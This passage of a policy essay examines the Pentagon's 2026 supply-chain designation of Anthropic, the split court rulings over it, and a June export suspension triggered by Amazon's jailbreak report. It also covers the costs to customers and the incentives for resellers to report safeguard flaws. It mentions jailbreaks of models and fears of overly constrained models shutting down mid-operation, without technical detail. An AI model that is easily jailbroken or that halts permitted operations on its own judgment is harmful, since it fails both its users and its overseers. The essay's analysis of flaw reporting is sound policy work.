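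The government's whole written case was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. He finished it after both announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not, and the government did not dispute that evidence. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

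The remaining issue was trust. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. But on 4 March, a day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

The Pentagon had a better argument than the memorandum suggests. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on such a supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

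But this is mainly a reason to buy from another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer made this point in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), and pointed out that Congress requires agencies to consider milder measures first. The government's lawyer said the Pentagon had to act quickly and feared "new red lines".

### Two courts, two answers

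Each statute sends challenges to a different court, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
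| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Next step | The government said it would appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment. She relied on the officials' own words and on the timing, since nobody at the Pentagon had called the restrictions a security risk in the two years they had been in place. She also found that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it reply before acting. Michael's central fear rested on a misunderstanding of the technology, which the company could easily have corrected.

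The appeals court gave the Pentagon more deference. The majority reasoned that a company can "manipulate" a system without intending harm, so it considered Anthropic's conduct and not its motive. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports her warning that the majority's reading covers any contractor willing and able to enforce contractual limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

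The statutes are worded differently, which may explain why the courts disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is. It doesn't explain why they disagreed about retaliation, because both courts were looking at largely the same events.

For now, Anthropic's position is much as MeriTalk described it in April, after the first rulings. The Pentagon may exclude Claude, and defence contractors may not use it in their Pentagon work, but they can use it in other work and civilian agencies can buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court for a rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court is likely to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour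 of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In March, officials penalised Anthropic for restricting the American military's use of its models too much, and in June for restricting use by hackers and foreigners too little. These positions are not contradictory, because they concern different users, but a company that read only the published rules could not have predicted either.

### Whether the June order was retaliation

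Lin's test for retaliation helps sort the evidence about June. Under the test, a company must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, but the government can still win by showing that it would have acted the same way anyway.

There is much less evidence of a motive to punish Anthropic behind the June order than behind the March action. Trump's and Hegseth's posts in February attacked Anthropic's ideology, and Michael's memorandum complained about its public statements. The reported text of Lutnick's letters does neither. The June order came from a different department and followed a real finding by Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and had little reason to want it punished. Officials had also spent the spring working with the company on Mythos, which the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use.

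Some evidence points the other way. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth celebrated the June order, writing that "every passing day" proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Hegseth is only one member of the cabinet, though, and did not issue the order. Officials also reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

Lutnick lifted the order after Anthropic built a classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report, as one would expect if the jailbreak was the real concern, but this is not conclusive. When the government argued before Lin that it would not have kept negotiating in March if it had wanted to punish Anthropic, she answered that officials could punish a company in public and then quietly make a deal with it. Trump's view also changed quickly. According to RUSI, he said after the G7 summit in mid-June that Anthropic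 was no longer a national security threat, about two weeks before his Commerce Secretary lifted the controls.

Amazon's finding probably triggered the order, and the bad relations may have made officials less patient. Uneven treatment is easier to show than retaliation. The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 more mildly, and no export order is publicly known against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which FAR.AI found cheap to jailbreak. Those two models may be less dangerous once jailbroken, but the government has not published a standard that would let anyone check.

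### What happened to customers

The June suspension interrupted defensive work. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that companies with access to Mythos were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), she warned that a blunt restriction could slow patching, split teams that include foreign engineers, and "push workarounds into less transparent channels". Her account, Legion's lawsuit and the British institute's interrupted tests all point to disruption and lost time, but nobody appears to have publicly traced a breach to the nineteen-day suspension.

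Customers' longer-term reactions are better documented for the supply-chain designation, because Anthropic had to prove its losses in court. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

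In March the Pentagon's chief information officer also ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into all current and future contracts. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members might have to re-engineer what they sell to the government. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

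There is much less public evidence that businesses rewrote contracts or bought backup models because of the June order. Lawyers advised them to, but many customers may have waited instead, since a second model costs money every month and Fable 5 was available again in less than three weeks.

### What firms do when they fear suspension

A company that fears suspension has reason to please officials even when no rule requires it to. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Bloomberg Government that companies would spend their time "competing for political favors" instead of building better tools. A lawyer quoted anonymously in the same article asked why the next developer would hand over its model for government testing if officials can act drastically on results that a developer thinks are wrong.

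So far the fear seems to have pushed developers towards voluntary review. RUSI argues that without a shared standard each company negotiates alone, and that one already labelled a supply-chain risk has little power to refuse. A common standard would at least let companies object together. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Developers might respond by dropping restrictions they believe are necessary for safety.

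Cooperation that officials can see may also hide a loss of candour that they can't. Suppose a cloud company that resells a model finds a way past its safeguards. Reporting the flaw is worth $2 million to the reseller, because its own customers face fewer attacks and nobody can later blame it for keeping quiet. A shutdown would cost it $40 million in lost sales. Reporting therefore pays only if the chance that the report causes a shutdown is below 5%:

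$2 million ÷ $40 million = 0.05

| Chance that the report causes a shutdown | Expected loss from a shutdown | Net result of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.4 million | Gain of $1.6 million |
| 5% | $2 million | Zero |
| 20% | $8 million | Loss of $6 million |

The reseller also risks a shutdown by staying silent, because somebody else may find the same flaw. If that risk is 10%, reporting raises the chance of a shutdown by only 10 percentage points, to 20%, but still costs the reseller $2 million on average.

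Amazon reported its jailbreak anyway. But it had never seen a report lead to a worldwide shutdown, and the next partner has.

Under protected reporting, the reseller could send its finding in confidence to the developer and an independent tester. Officials would promise not to suspend the model because of the report until the developer had had time, say a week, to fix the fault, unless attackers were already exploiting it. If this cut the chance of a shutdown from 20% to 2%, the expected loss would fall to $0.8 million and reporting would again be worth $1.2 million to the reseller. Executive Order 14409 provides for confidentiality when developers share their models, but it contains no protection of this kind.

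The protection is weakest for the worst flaws. No government would promise to leave a model running during an attack on a power grid, so a partner that finds a very dangerous flaw would still expect reporting it to lead to a shutdown. A legal duty to report may be necessary in those cases. If reporting carried a 20% chance of shutdown and silence carried no other risk, the expected penalty for concealment would have to exceed $6 million for reporting to cost less. A partner that sells a competing model might instead gain from a shutdown and exaggerate what it found, which is partly why there is an independent tester.

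### Limiting the damage

Notice is the remedy with the most legal support. In August the D.C. Circuit ruled on Hesai, a company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". Lin read that ruling to mean that officials must disclose their unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before they call an organisation a security risk, unless they can show a particular need for speed. It is unclear whether courts would require the same before an export control letter. The government also had a stronger case for urgency in June than in March, because anyone with a subscription could have tried the jailbreak.

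Notice to the developer does little for customers, who also need time to move their work. Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months by requiring Anthropic to keep serving the military, in the same post that called the company a threat to national security. In June, no customers got a wind-down period. Such a period makes sense only if continued use is tolerable for a while, which is more likely for a hospital scanning its own code than for an anonymous new subscriber.

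Automatic expiry would force officials to re-examine their evidence. Lutnick's order had no end date, and the Pentagon's designation is permanent. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit would not have affected a nineteen-day suspension. A seven-day first order, renewable only with written findings, would have required two renewals in June. This would work only if officials did not renew orders by habit, and no one has yet tried it on an AI model.

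The US government has partly tested an exemption for defenders through Lutnick's list of approved Mythos 5 users, which officials produced two weeks after the order. If they had agreed on it beforehand, the exemption could have applied from the first evening. A list also depends on officials knowing who the important defenders are, and this one left out every foreign hospital and bank.

Courts can review a suspension quickly, though perhaps not quickly enough. Anthropic sued over the designation on 9 March, and Lin granted a preliminary injunction 17 days later. At that speed, a customer who sued on the night of 12 June would have had a ruling on 29 June, the day before Lutnick lifted the order. The result also depends on the court. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference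 in an active military conflict. Judges have no special skill in rating jailbreaks, but an independent technical panel could give them and officials a common set of facts within days, if its members had access to the model and no stake in the outcome.

Compensation would make officials consider costs that now fall on other people, but a department worried about its budget might hesitate to issue a justified order. Paying only when a reviewer finds the order unreasonable would reduce that problem, although customers would wait months for the money. Neither of the disputes with Anthropic has tested compensation. Lin's remedies were a declaration, the cancellation of the designation and an injunction, none of which repays customers for lost work.

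Providers can promise to fight suspension orders in court, as Microsoft did to its European customers after the American tariff announcements of spring 2025, according to RUSI. Those customers lost access to Fable 5, which Microsoft resold through its cloud, but the June order did not really test the pledge because Lutnick's letter was addressed to Anthropic. A customer who wants protection against that kind of order needs a promise from the developer as well as the reseller.

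Anthropic's own record suggests that providers are most likely to keep such a promise and go to court when an exclusion is long. It sued within a week of receiving the supply-chain designation, which was permanent and threatened billions of dollars in revenue. In June, when a quick deal was in reach, it negotiated instead. Customers who fear a sudden outage of two or three weeks should probably rely on a second supplier.
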